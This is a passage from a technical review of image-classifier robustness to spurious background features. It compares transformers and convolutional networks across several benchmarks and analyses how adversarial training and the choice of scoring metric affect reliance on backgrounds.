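The difference is much smaller on a second measure that uses the same kind of images. Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto both a water and a land background and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same when the background changed. ViT-B/16 was consistent for 93.9% of the pairs and BiT R50x3 for 92.9%, a one-point lead compared with 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy. The test used 11,788 pairs, the size of the whole CUB dataset, so it probably included birds from the training set.

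The transformers' advantage seems to come from learning more from the few mismatched birds. The researchers removed a growing share of the 56 waterbirds on land before fine-tuning. With 90% of them gone, BiT R50x1 did little better than guessing on its worst group, while ViT-S/16's accuracy fell more slowly. ImageNet-9 and Salient ImageNet usually test models that are already trained, so they don't measure this ability.

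On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 was also better than BiT R50x3 at distinguishing birds from empty landscapes. The researchers gave each image a score meant to be higher for birds. A random bird picture outscored a random landscape 91% of the time for ViT-B/16 but only 59% for BiT R50x3, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, where the models classified hair as grey or not grey and the correlation was with gender. ViT-B/16 scored 88% there and BiT R50x3 scored 85%.

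Ghosal and colleagues credit the transformers' global attention. When they restricted attention to nearby patches at test time, worst-group accuracy fell steadily. But the model had trained with full attention, so accuracy could also have fallen because the restriction was unfamiliar. Training a model with local attention from the start would be a better test.

### ImageNet-9

On ImageNet-9, the ranking of models depends on which score is used. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) found that ViT-L/16 was the most accurate with random backgrounds, at 81.7%, followed by ResNet-50 at 78.9% and BiT R101x3 at 76.6%. But BiT had the smallest background gap, at 4.6 points, compared with 6.8 for ViT and 7.3 for ResNet-50. On a "challenge" score for how well a model withstands background changes, ResNet-50 came first with 22.3%, ahead of ViT with 20.0% and BiT with 3.8%.

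The ResNet-50 scores came from earlier work, and using the scores published by Xiao and colleagues instead would change the result. In their table, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a gap of 6.0 points, which is smaller than ViT's.

A year later, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) published a wider comparison, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They tested 13 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers but not attention, and Swin, a transformer that limits attention to windows that shift from layer to layer.

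| Model | Type | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 95.2 | 92.3 | 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 94.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 92.4 | 88.0 | 4.3 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 93.0 | 88.5 | 4.5 |
| BiT R101x3 | Convolutional | 81.2 | 76.7 | 4.5 |
| BiT R50x1 | Convolutional | 83.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 |

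Convolutional networks have both the smallest and the largest gaps, so a paper that tested only BiT and one that tested only ConvNeXt could reach opposite conclusions about the family. The differences among the top models are small for a test with 4,050 images.

BiT's low accuracy may be partly due to how the images were prepared. Pinto and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 78.2% for BiT R101x3 in their main results, but 84.2% in an appendix on the effect of image preparation. Its ImageNet-9 scores are nearly identical in the 2021 and 2022 papers, so both papers may understate its accuracy. ViT-L/16, by contrast, scored 81.7% on Mixed-Rand in the first paper and 90.1% in the second, probably because the two papers used different trained versions. This 8.4-point gap within one architecture is much larger than the 2.3-point gap between ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-XL.

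Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention protects a model from easy cues. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuned each model on these pairs. When they replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell from 100% to between 48% and 53%, about chance. Replacing the photographs barely changed accuracy, except for ViT-L/16, which lost about four points. So both kinds of network relied almost entirely on the digit, the simpler half.

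### Salient ImageNet-1M and RIVAL10

Convolutional networks seem to do better than transformers on the noise tests. Singla and colleagues studied 42 models and found that relative core sensitivity (RCS), the normalized difference between core and spurious accuracy, averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Two zero-shot CLIP transformers scored lowest, at 0.14 and 0.12. The researchers concluded that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features and suggested that this may be because they have weaker built-in assumptions about images.

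The losses of accuracy behind these scores tell a different story:

| Training | Network | Accuracy without noise (%) | Loss with noise outside the object (points) | Loss with noise on the object (points) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| Labels, heavy augmentation | DeiT-S/16 | 93.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 0.34 |
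| DINO | ViT-S/16 | 91.2 | 5.8 | 21.2 | 0.34 |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 12.9 | 37.5 | 0.28 |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 |

Noise outside the object reduced ResNet-50's accuracy almost five times as much as it reduced DeiT-S/16's. DeiT still has the lower RCS, because noise on the object hardly affected it either.

CLIP is also at a disadvantage because it gets many of these pictures wrong even without noise, and those errors lower both core and spurious accuracy. If noise outside the object had done no damage to CLIP ViT-B/16, its core accuracy would be 76.6%, its spurious accuracy would still be 58.9%, and its RCS would be 0.27. That is far below ResNet-50's 0.46, even though such a model would show no sign of using the background. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that CLIP relies heavily on spurious features.

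The formula for RCS comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) presents RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes, such as ship, bird and truck. Workers outlined the whole object by hand, so the masks don't depend on what a neural network responds to. The paper's score, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), uses accuracy under background noise in place of core accuracy, and accuracy under noise on the object in place of spurious accuracy. A score of 1 means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than background noise does, by the largest gap possible given the model's average accuracy under noise. A score of 0 means that both kinds of noise lower accuracy equally, and a negative score means that background noise lowers it more.

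The researchers kept each pretrained network fixed, trained a new linear classifier on its features, and tested it at seven noise levels. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise grew, the transformers' RFS rose while the ResNets' stayed roughly constant. DeiT had a far lower RFS than ViT, and CLIP models had a lower RFS than label-trained models of the same kind.

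This helps explain why the two noise tests disagree. Salient ImageNet-1M uses a single noise level, a standard deviation of 0.25. RIVAL10's levels run from about 0.12 to 0.82, so 0.25 is near the low end, where transformers do worst. Stronger noise might have changed the ranking on Salient ImageNet too.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention away from a noisy region, but noise tolerance may be a simpler explanation. As with RCS, a model that tolerates mild noise on the object will have a low RFS at first, whether or not it uses the background. Once the noise is strong enough to hide the object, the model's accuracy on those images must fall, and its RFS rises if it still tolerates noise on the background.

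### Which comparisons hold the other factors fixed

Most of the averages above mix architecture with training data, augmentation and size. These comparisons come closest to changing one thing at a time:

| Benchmark | Models | What they share | What else differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Each BiT network after ImageNet-21k and after ImageNet-1k | Architecture, fine-tuning data | Number of classes in pretraining | 12 to 20 points higher after ImageNet-21k |
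| Waterbirds | ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-21k, approximate size | Training recipe | Transformer 10.4 points ahead |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 | ImageNet-1k, approximate size | Training recipe, especially augmentation | Transformer 16.8 points behind |
| ImageNet-9 | ConvNeXt and ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | Training recipe | ConvNeXt's gap 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller |
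| Salient ImageNet-1M | ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, both trained with DINO | Pretraining data and method, linear classifier, approximate size | Details of the recipe | Equal RCS |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | CLIP's ResNets and transformers | Pretraining data and objective, zero-shot use | Size, accuracy without noise | RCS of 0.25 for ResNets and 0.13 for transformers |

The DINO pair is the cleanest comparison of architectures, and it shows no difference. The transformers' apparent disadvantage also disappears with MoCo-v3, another method that trains without labels. Its ResNet-50 has an RCS of 0.28, and its two transformers have 0.34 and 0.29.

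### Whether the amount of pretraining data explains the reversals

More pretraining data clearly helps on Waterbirds. The BiT results are the best evidence, because the architecture stays the same. The transformers gained even more, between 30 and 45 points, but the change from DeiT to ViT also removes DeiT's heavy augmentation. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that transformers need large-scale pretraining to be robust, although their experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of removing the augmentation.

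In the noise tests on RIVAL10, DeiT scores below ViT, and Moayeri and colleagues think heavy augmentation may have made it more sensitive to backgrounds. Singla and colleagues offer a similar conjecture, since some modern augmentations may damage the object in the training image. But DINO and MoCo-v3 also use augmentation, and transformers trained with them had a higher RCS than those trained with labels. DeiT's low scores could also come from its tolerance of noise.

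Pretraining data alone can't explain the ranking on ImageNet-9. When every model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt did slightly better than the transformers and BiT did much worse. On Waterbirds, transformers with the same pretraining beat BiT, but they might not have beaten ConvNeXt.

### Whether zero-shot use explains CLIP's low scores

On Salient ImageNet-1M, CLIP was tested zero-shot, while the other models had learned those exact classes from labels. Singla and colleagues suggest that the text may introduce additional spurious correlations. Zero-shot use probably lowers CLIP's RCS in any case, because CLIP then makes more errors on clean images.

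But it can't be the whole explanation. On RIVAL10, CLIP was tested with a linear classifier trained on labels. Its transformers reached 98% to 99% accuracy, but CLIP still had a lower RFS than label-trained models. SimCLR, which trains without text by matching two altered copies of a picture, also lowered RFS in a ResNet-50. Both methods are contrastive, which means they bring the features of matching inputs together and push others apart. Something about contrastive training may therefore matter more than text.

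To measure the effect of zero-shot use, researchers would have to test the same CLIP network on the same pictures, both zero-shot and with a linear classifier. Moayeri and colleagues tested only the linear classifiers, and Singla and colleagues tested only the zero-shot models. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet lowered the accuracy of some CLIP-type models on ObjectNet.

CounterAnimal doesn't settle the question either, because the order of CLIP and ImageNet models there depended on which model selected the pictures.

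### How the networks react to damaged regions

A benchmark that damages part of an image also measures how robust a network is to the damage itself. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the method of removing a region rather than by the loss of its content.

The main comparison tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size on 10,000 pictures with patches of 16 by 16 pixels removed. Both models were trained on ImageNet with only random cropping and flipping. With a quarter of the picture removed, the ResNet's answers were mostly unrelated to its original ones. When the transformer's answer changed, the new answer tended to be a related class.

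This comparison is unfair to the ResNet because convolutional filters can't skip removed patches. The ResNet received black patches in their place, while the transformer received fewer patches. After both models were retrained with half of the patches removed at random, the ResNet became much more stable and the transformer hardly changed. Much of the ResNet's weakness therefore came from a lack of training on images with black patches.

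Missingness bias makes some results on RIVAL10 harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey and found that transformers kept most of their accuracy. When they trained new linear classifiers on the grey pictures, only those using transformer features avoided a loss of accuracy. They take this as a sign that changing one region of a picture affects a transformer's representation of the other regions less than a ResNet's. That may be right, but it doesn't mean that the ResNets had relied on the content of the backgrounds.

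The same bias doesn't easily explain the higher RCS of convolutional networks. If noise added the same number of errors wherever it appeared, core and spurious accuracy would move closer together and RCS would fall. A better explanation is that noise on the object lowers accuracy far more in most convolutional networks than in transformers. This raises the convolutional networks' RCS even if both kinds of network use backgrounds equally.

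### Whether the number of classes matters

The benchmarks range from two classes in Waterbirds to 1,000 in Salient ImageNet-1M. Mild noise can hide the fine detail that a model needs to tell two breeds of dog apart but doesn't need to tell a dog from a ship. CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 99.2% of the RIVAL10 pictures correctly and 76.6% of those in Salient ImageNet-1M, so errors unrelated to backgrounds affect its RCS much more than its RFS.

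The direct evidence that the number of classes affects background reliance is weak. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 144 classes instead of nine, its background gap fell by only 2.3 points. They didn't repeat this with a transformer. CLIP also scores low on both the ten-class RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, so its low scores don't depend on having many classes.

The choice of classes in a benchmark may matter more than their number. On RIVAL10, several models of similar size often classified ships worse when noise was added to the background than when it was added to the ship. ViT was an exception and relied mostly on the object in every class. Replacing ships with another vehicle could noticeably change an average over the ten classes.

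### The 2026 scaling study

Sarridis and colleagues tested much newer models, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Their 194 vision-language models span 16 families and 24 training datasets, and range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. All classified images zero-shot.

Besides CelebA, the researchers used UrbanCars, in which each image shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The two spurious features are the background, which can be urban or rural, and the second object, which might be a traffic light or a cow. Combining car type, background and object gives eight groups. In the text descriptions, the researchers used car types like "sedan" and "jeep" instead of "urban" and "country" to avoid hinting at the background.

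ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy fairly well on CelebA but poorly on UrbanCars. Model size and the amount of training data also behaved differently:

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The researchers also compared models that differed only in the size of the transformer. Across 26 such pairs, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet, 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The same model can appear in several pairs, since a series of four sizes gives six pairs.

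The UrbanCars average doesn't show how erratically accuracy changes with model size. For CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. Most scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests groups of 125 pictures, but a sample of that size wouldn't usually produce swings this large. The zero-shot method might, because with only two possible answers, a model that leans slightly towards "truck" or "pickup" can fail on a whole group of urban cars even if it ignores the background.

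The choice of wording affects the results. When the researchers used 80 phrasings for each class, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. They count another correlation of 0.19 in their table as statistically significant. So the effect of size is weak, but it is probably too early to rule it out.

The second object seems to explain more of why larger models gain so little than the background does. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49 when only the background conflicted with the car, nearly the same as when nothing conflicted (0.52). It fell to 0.25 when only the second object conflicted and to 0.16 when both did. CounterAnimal, where larger CLIP models had smaller gaps, varies the background and has no planted second object, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

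Training data was a better predictor, but the effect of its quality is hard to isolate. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. The researchers attribute this gap of almost 25 points to filtering alone, but DFNDR-2B also adds training signals from other models. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but lacks these signals, averaged 62.8%. The averages also cover different architectures.

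The study has no matched comparison of transformers and convolutional networks. The average UrbanCars score was 61.9% for models with a ConvNeXt image encoder, 53.3% for the standard CLIP transformers and 50.8% for models with a ResNet encoder. As on ImageNet-9, one convolutional family scored above a transformer family and the other below it, but their training data differ too much to attribute the differences to architecture.

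Increasing a transformer's patch size has similar effects on several benchmarks. Larger patches give the model a coarser view of the picture. Increasing them from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched pairs, with an average drop of 6.8 points across all seven. It also lowered RFS on RIVAL10 and RCS on Salient ImageNet-1M. CelebA is the exception, with an average gain of 1.6 points, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture.

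### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate the effects of architecture and data, researchers would need to train the networks themselves instead of comparing published ones. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 would be a suitable pair because they are similar in size, with 88 and 86 million parameters. Each would train on all of ImageNet-21k and on a random tenth of it with the same classes, using light and heavy augmentation in both cases. With three runs per combination, this makes 24 pretrained networks. To address the question about CLIP, researchers could also train both architectures on image-text pairs and test each zero-shot and with a linear classifier.

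Researchers should use the same photographs and hand-drawn object masks in every test to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the test type. They could paste the objects onto backgrounds from the same class and from random classes, add noise at several strengths, and build a fine-tuning set with a planted correlation. They should score the answers in both broad and narrow classes. For the noise tests, they should also retrain a copy of each network on partly noisy pictures, as Jain and colleagues did with missing patches, so that the noise itself is familiar.

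If transformers do better than convolutional networks after training on the full dataset but worse after training on the smaller one, regardless of augmentation, the amount of data explains the reversal on Waterbirds. If the order changes only with augmentation, DeiT's training recipe is the likelier cause. If the same trained networks rank differently on pasted backgrounds than on noise, the disagreement comes from the tests. Running the existing DINO and CLIP pairs on Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 would be an easier first step, since the two models in each pair already share training data and method.

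## Adversarial training: a case where five benchmarks mostly agree

Comparing networks with and without adversarial training is more controlled than comparing different architectures, because researchers can train the same network on the same images both ways. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compares twenty adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones on ObjectNet, RIVAL10, Salient ImageNet-1M, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. Most of the results suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on backgrounds. This was unexpected, because earlier work tended to blame spurious features for making networks easy to attack.

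### Two ways to limit an attack

In adversarial training, the change to each image, called an attack, has to stay within a budget, ε. There are two common ways to measure its size:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An attacker who changes one part of the picture a lot has less budget left for the rest.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single value. An attacker can change every value by the full budget at once.

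A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An L2 budget of 3 can change all of them by about 0.008, or a few of them by much more. An L∞ budget of 4/255 can change every value, but only by up to about 0.016.

The twenty networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, trained with five budgets for each norm. All are less accurate on normal pictures than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is 75.8% after ordinary training, 56.1% with the largest L2 budget and 54.5% with the largest L∞ budget.

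### Why an attack can make spurious features useful

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X, using weights θ. Y depends only on the core features, and the spurious features are merely correlated with them. The adversarial loss is the expected squared error after the worst alteration δ that the budget allows:

L(θ) = E[ max (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ], over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

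where ⟨X + δ, θ⟩ is the weighted sum of the altered features. If the data follow a normal distribution, this is the same as

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The attack adds the term ε‖θ‖_q, which penalizes large weights. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, an L2 attack penalizes the L2 norm of the weights, while an L∞ attack penalizes the sum of their absolute values.

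For example, suppose the core feature X₁ has variance 1, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 0.01, and the spurious feature X₂ is X₁ plus noise of variance 0.04. One rule puts a weight of 1 on X₁. The other puts a weight of ½ on each feature. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives these losses:

| Attack | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| L2 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| L∞ | 0.340 | 0.383 |
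| L∞, with X₂ three times as large | 0.340 | 0.206 |

Without an attack, using the core feature alone is better. Under an L2 attack, splitting the weight equally between the core and spurious features helps, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. The norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71. Under an L∞ attack, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight gains nothing unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If X₂ is three times as large, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect as ½ did before, and the sum of the weights falls from 1 to 0.67.

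Simulations by Moayeri and colleagues followed the same pattern. Larger L2 budgets moved weight onto the spurious features, while L∞ budgets did so only when those features had a larger scale. When the researchers broke the correlation, models that used all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core ones.

An important limitation of the theory is that, in its linear model, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase their use. Real networks already use backgrounds, and the theory doesn't show whether adversarial training might reduce that use. It also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for backgrounds but not for an object's colour, for example.

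In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that L∞ perturbations can make a classifier that already uses the spurious feature more robust when the correlation is moderate. The benefit can persist under a strong correlation if the core feature separates the classes more easily than the spurious one. L2 perturbations had no consistent benefit. The experiments used only artificial data with two features, so they show that L∞ training could help or hurt robustness, but not what it does on photographs.

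Some direct evidence also suggests that a spurious feature can help against attacks. Moayeri and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made most pictures in five classes redder and most in the other five greener. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way. The stronger the correlation between colour and class, the more accurate the networks were on test pictures with the same colour pattern, and this gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack. A small attack probably can't undo a colour shift that covers the whole picture.

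### Results on the five benchmarks

The table compares the adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. For each norm there are ten networks.

| Benchmark | Score | L2 training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background gap | Larger for 9 of 10 | Larger for 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy on matching backgrounds minus accuracy on mismatched ones | Larger for 10 of 10 | Larger for 6 of 10 |
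| RIVAL10 | Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative core sensitivity (RCS) | Lower | Not consistently lower |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |

On ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. Lower accuracy leaves less room for a gap, so Moayeri and colleagues also divided the ImageNet-9 gap by accuracy on Mixed-Same, the images whose backgrounds come from the correct class. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of that accuracy for the ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

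But weaker networks tend to lose more on this test even without adversarial training. In Xiao and colleagues' published scores, an ordinary MobileNet-v3 had a relative loss of 19.5%. Since larger budgets also reduce ordinary accuracy, some of the increase in the gap may come from worse object recognition.

For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new last layer on each network's fixed features, using the usual training set. A larger gap could mean that adversarial training weakened the bird features or strengthened the background features. Retraining the last layer on balanced images, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for ordinary networks, would help distinguish these two explanations. If accuracy on mismatched birds recovered fully, the bird features would still be good.

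The RIVAL10 paper by Moayeri and colleagues had already found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group of models. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. The size of the budget hardly mattered in that paper, whereas the later one reports that RFS falls as the budget grows. Heatmaps of the image areas each prediction relied on overlapped with the objects about equally for all kinds of model, so they did not show the difference in RFS.

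### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

To test whether broken correlations were the problem, Moayeri and colleagues compared ObjectNet with ImageNet-C, which is ImageNet's test pictures with noise, blur and other damage that affects object and background alike and leaves their correlation intact. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy across the networks, but on ObjectNet that fraction was lower after adversarial training. They concluded that adversarial training hurts robustness specifically when spurious correlations break.

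A constant share of ImageNet accuracy is the wrong baseline for ObjectNet, however. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Among the ordinary ones, ObjectNet accuracy rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy (r² = 0.95) on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On such a line, the share can fall as models get less accurate. In the scores from Taesiri and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 48% of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, while AlexNet keeps 25%. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as AlexNet, so it should keep a smaller share than the ordinary ResNet-50 even if adversarial training has no effect on background reliance.

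Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is above or below the line. Excluding the ordinary models, those that did better than expected under attack tended to do slightly worse than expected on ObjectNet (a correlation of −0.26). This fits the conclusion about adversarial training, but only weakly, and some of these models had extra training data, which can help on ObjectNet for other reasons.

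ObjectNet's changes of viewpoint are a second problem. Moayeri and colleagues describe ObjectNet as affecting only spurious features, but its rotations and viewpoints also change how the objects look. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, tested such changes separately. They used an image generator to edit 4,352 ImageNet pictures of animals, altering the background, size, position or rotation of the animal. These are the losses of accuracy in points:

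| Change | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 | −2.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 | +0.3 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 | +1.9 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 | +4.3 |
| Animal rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 | +6.8 |

Rotation widened the adversarially trained network's accuracy deficit by more than three times as many percentage points as random backgrounds did. Rotation still has the larger effect if we divide each network's loss by its accuracy on the original pictures, which was 92.7% for the ordinary network and 82.0% for the adversarially trained one. By that measure, the ordinary network lost 14% of its accuracy on random backgrounds and the adversarially trained one lost 19%, while under rotation they lost 27% and 39%. These rotations are within the plane of the picture,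 while ObjectNet's workers turned real objects in three dimensions, so the figures don't transfer exactly. They still suggest that much of the extra loss on ObjectNet could come from rotation.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, at least for L∞ training. It proves that, for a simple classification task, robustness to small L∞ noise nearly rules out robustness to rotations and shifts. A model can resist the noise by relying on one strong feature in a known position, but it then fails when that feature moves.

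ImageNet-C is not a neutral control either. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to attacks goes together with robustness to random noise, and they found that adversarially trained networks are less robust to reduced contrast. The constant share on ImageNet-C may therefore average gains on some kinds of damage with losses on others. For these reasons, ObjectNet provides the weakest evidence of the five benchmarks that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds.

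### The disagreement between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M

L∞ training lowered RFS on RIVAL10 but did not consistently lower RCS on Salient ImageNet-1M, although the two scores use the same formula.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is responsible. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have similar backgrounds, so a small change to a background can make it resemble a wrong class's. In the linear model, this means the spurious features have a small scale. RIVAL10's ten broad classes have more distinct backgrounds, so their spurious features have a larger scale, and L∞ training should increase reliance on them.

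The training procedure makes this explanation doubtful. All twenty networks were adversarially trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for RIVAL10 the researchers only fitted a new last layer to the fixed features. The linear model describes adversarial training, and the features therefore had the same scale at that stage for every benchmark. The number of classes could still matter through the new last layer, but the theory doesn't cover this.

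The results on Waterbirds don't fit the explanation well either. Waterbirds has only two classes, with very distinct backgrounds, and networks tested on it also get a new last layer. If the explanation were right, L∞ training should increase the gap there at least as reliably as it lowers RFS on RIVAL10, but the gap increased for only six of ten networks.

The object masks may matter more. People drew RIVAL10's masks by hand, while Salient ImageNet-1M's mark the regions that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 responded to. Noise in those regions may be especially harmful to other adversarially trained networks, which would raise their RCS. But it would probably raise the RCS of L2 networks too, so it can't easily explain why only theirs fell.

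RIVAL10's pictures come from 20 ImageNet classes, so researchers could score the same noisy pictures with both the original 1,000-class networks and the new ten-class layers. If L∞ training lowered the score only with ten classes, the number of classes would be a good explanation.

Even the lower RCS after L2 training is hard to interpret. Singla and colleagues had tested two budgets on ResNet-50:

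| Training | Accuracy without noise (%) | Loss with noise outside the object (points) | Loss with noise on the object (points) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 |
| L2, budget 1 | 91.7 | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 |
| L2, budget 3 | 82.0 | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

RCS fell only with the larger budget, and the network trained with that budget lost less accuracy than the ordinary one when the noise was outside the object. Its RCS was low partly because it made more errors on clean pictures and partly because noise on the object reduced its accuracy less. Even if noise outside the object had not reduced its accuracy at all, its RCS would have been only 0.42. On ResNet-18, the larger budget also lowered RCS, from 0.42 to 0.31, but the accuracy loss from noise outside the object rose slightly, from 6.7 to 8.0 points.

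### How much the agreement counts for

Later work, such as *Corner Cases* (2025), cites the increased reliance on spurious features as an established result. The five benchmarks are not five independent confirmations, though, because all the tests used the same twenty networks, which share two architectures and one training recipe. RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M also share a noise method and a formula, and they come from overlapping teams at the University of Maryland, who also ran this comparison. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds come from other groups and work differently, so their agreement with the two noise tests is more informative than the noise tests' agreement with each other.

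Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on ten adversarially trained Wide ResNets and on five other convolutional architectures trained with an L2 budget of 3. The results were mostly similar, so the pattern is probably not specific to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. But some Wide ResNets had smaller background gaps than the ordinary network, and the researchers note that their theory doesn't explain cases where L∞ training seems to reduce reliance on backgrounds.

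Testing more architectures doesn't rule out lower accuracy as an explanation, because it could affect all five scores in the same direction. The difference between the two norms is more convincing, because each L2 network has an L∞ counterpart with similar ImageNet accuracy (within 1.6 points for all five ResNet-50 pairs). L2 training increased the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds more often than L∞ training did, as the linear model predicts, and lower accuracy alone can't easily explain that difference.

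It is less certain how much adversarial training increases background reliance. Comparing two networks of nearly equal accuracy would help, such as the collection's ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 1 (70.4% on ImageNet) and its ordinary ResNet-18 (69.8%). If the ResNet-50 still had the larger background gap, lower accuracy would be unlikely to explain it, although the two networks also differ in depth.

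## How the choice of score changes a ranking

The lower ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained networks makes their results hard to interpret, because every score in use depends on accuracy, each in its own way. This can change the order of models even when everyone tests them on the same pictures. There are five main types of score:

- accuracy under shift, which counts only the changed pictures, such as ImageNet-9's objects on random backgrounds
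- the absolute gap, which is the number of points a model loses
- the relative gap, which divides the loss by the model's accuracy before the change, or the rise in errors by its error rate before the change
- worst-group accuracy
- normalized sensitivity, used in RCS and RFS, which divides the gap by the largest one possible at the model's average accuracy

### Three networks in three different orders

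The table applies these scores to three ImageNet-trained networks tested by Xiao and colleagues. "Before" is accuracy on Mixed-Same, where backgrounds come from the right class, and "after" is accuracy on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are random. The last row applies the RCS formula to these two accuracies.

| Score | ResNet-50 | DPN-92 | MobileNet-v3 | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after (%) | 76.3 | 77.6 | 56.1 | DPN, ResNet, MobileNet |
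| Absolute gap (points) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 13.6 | ResNet, DPN, MobileNet |
| Share of accuracy lost (%) | 7.3 | 9.1 | 19.5 | ResNet, DPN, MobileNet |
| Increase in error rate (%) | 34 | 53 | 45 | ResNet, MobileNet, DPN |
| Normalized gap | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 | ResNet, MobileNet, DPN |

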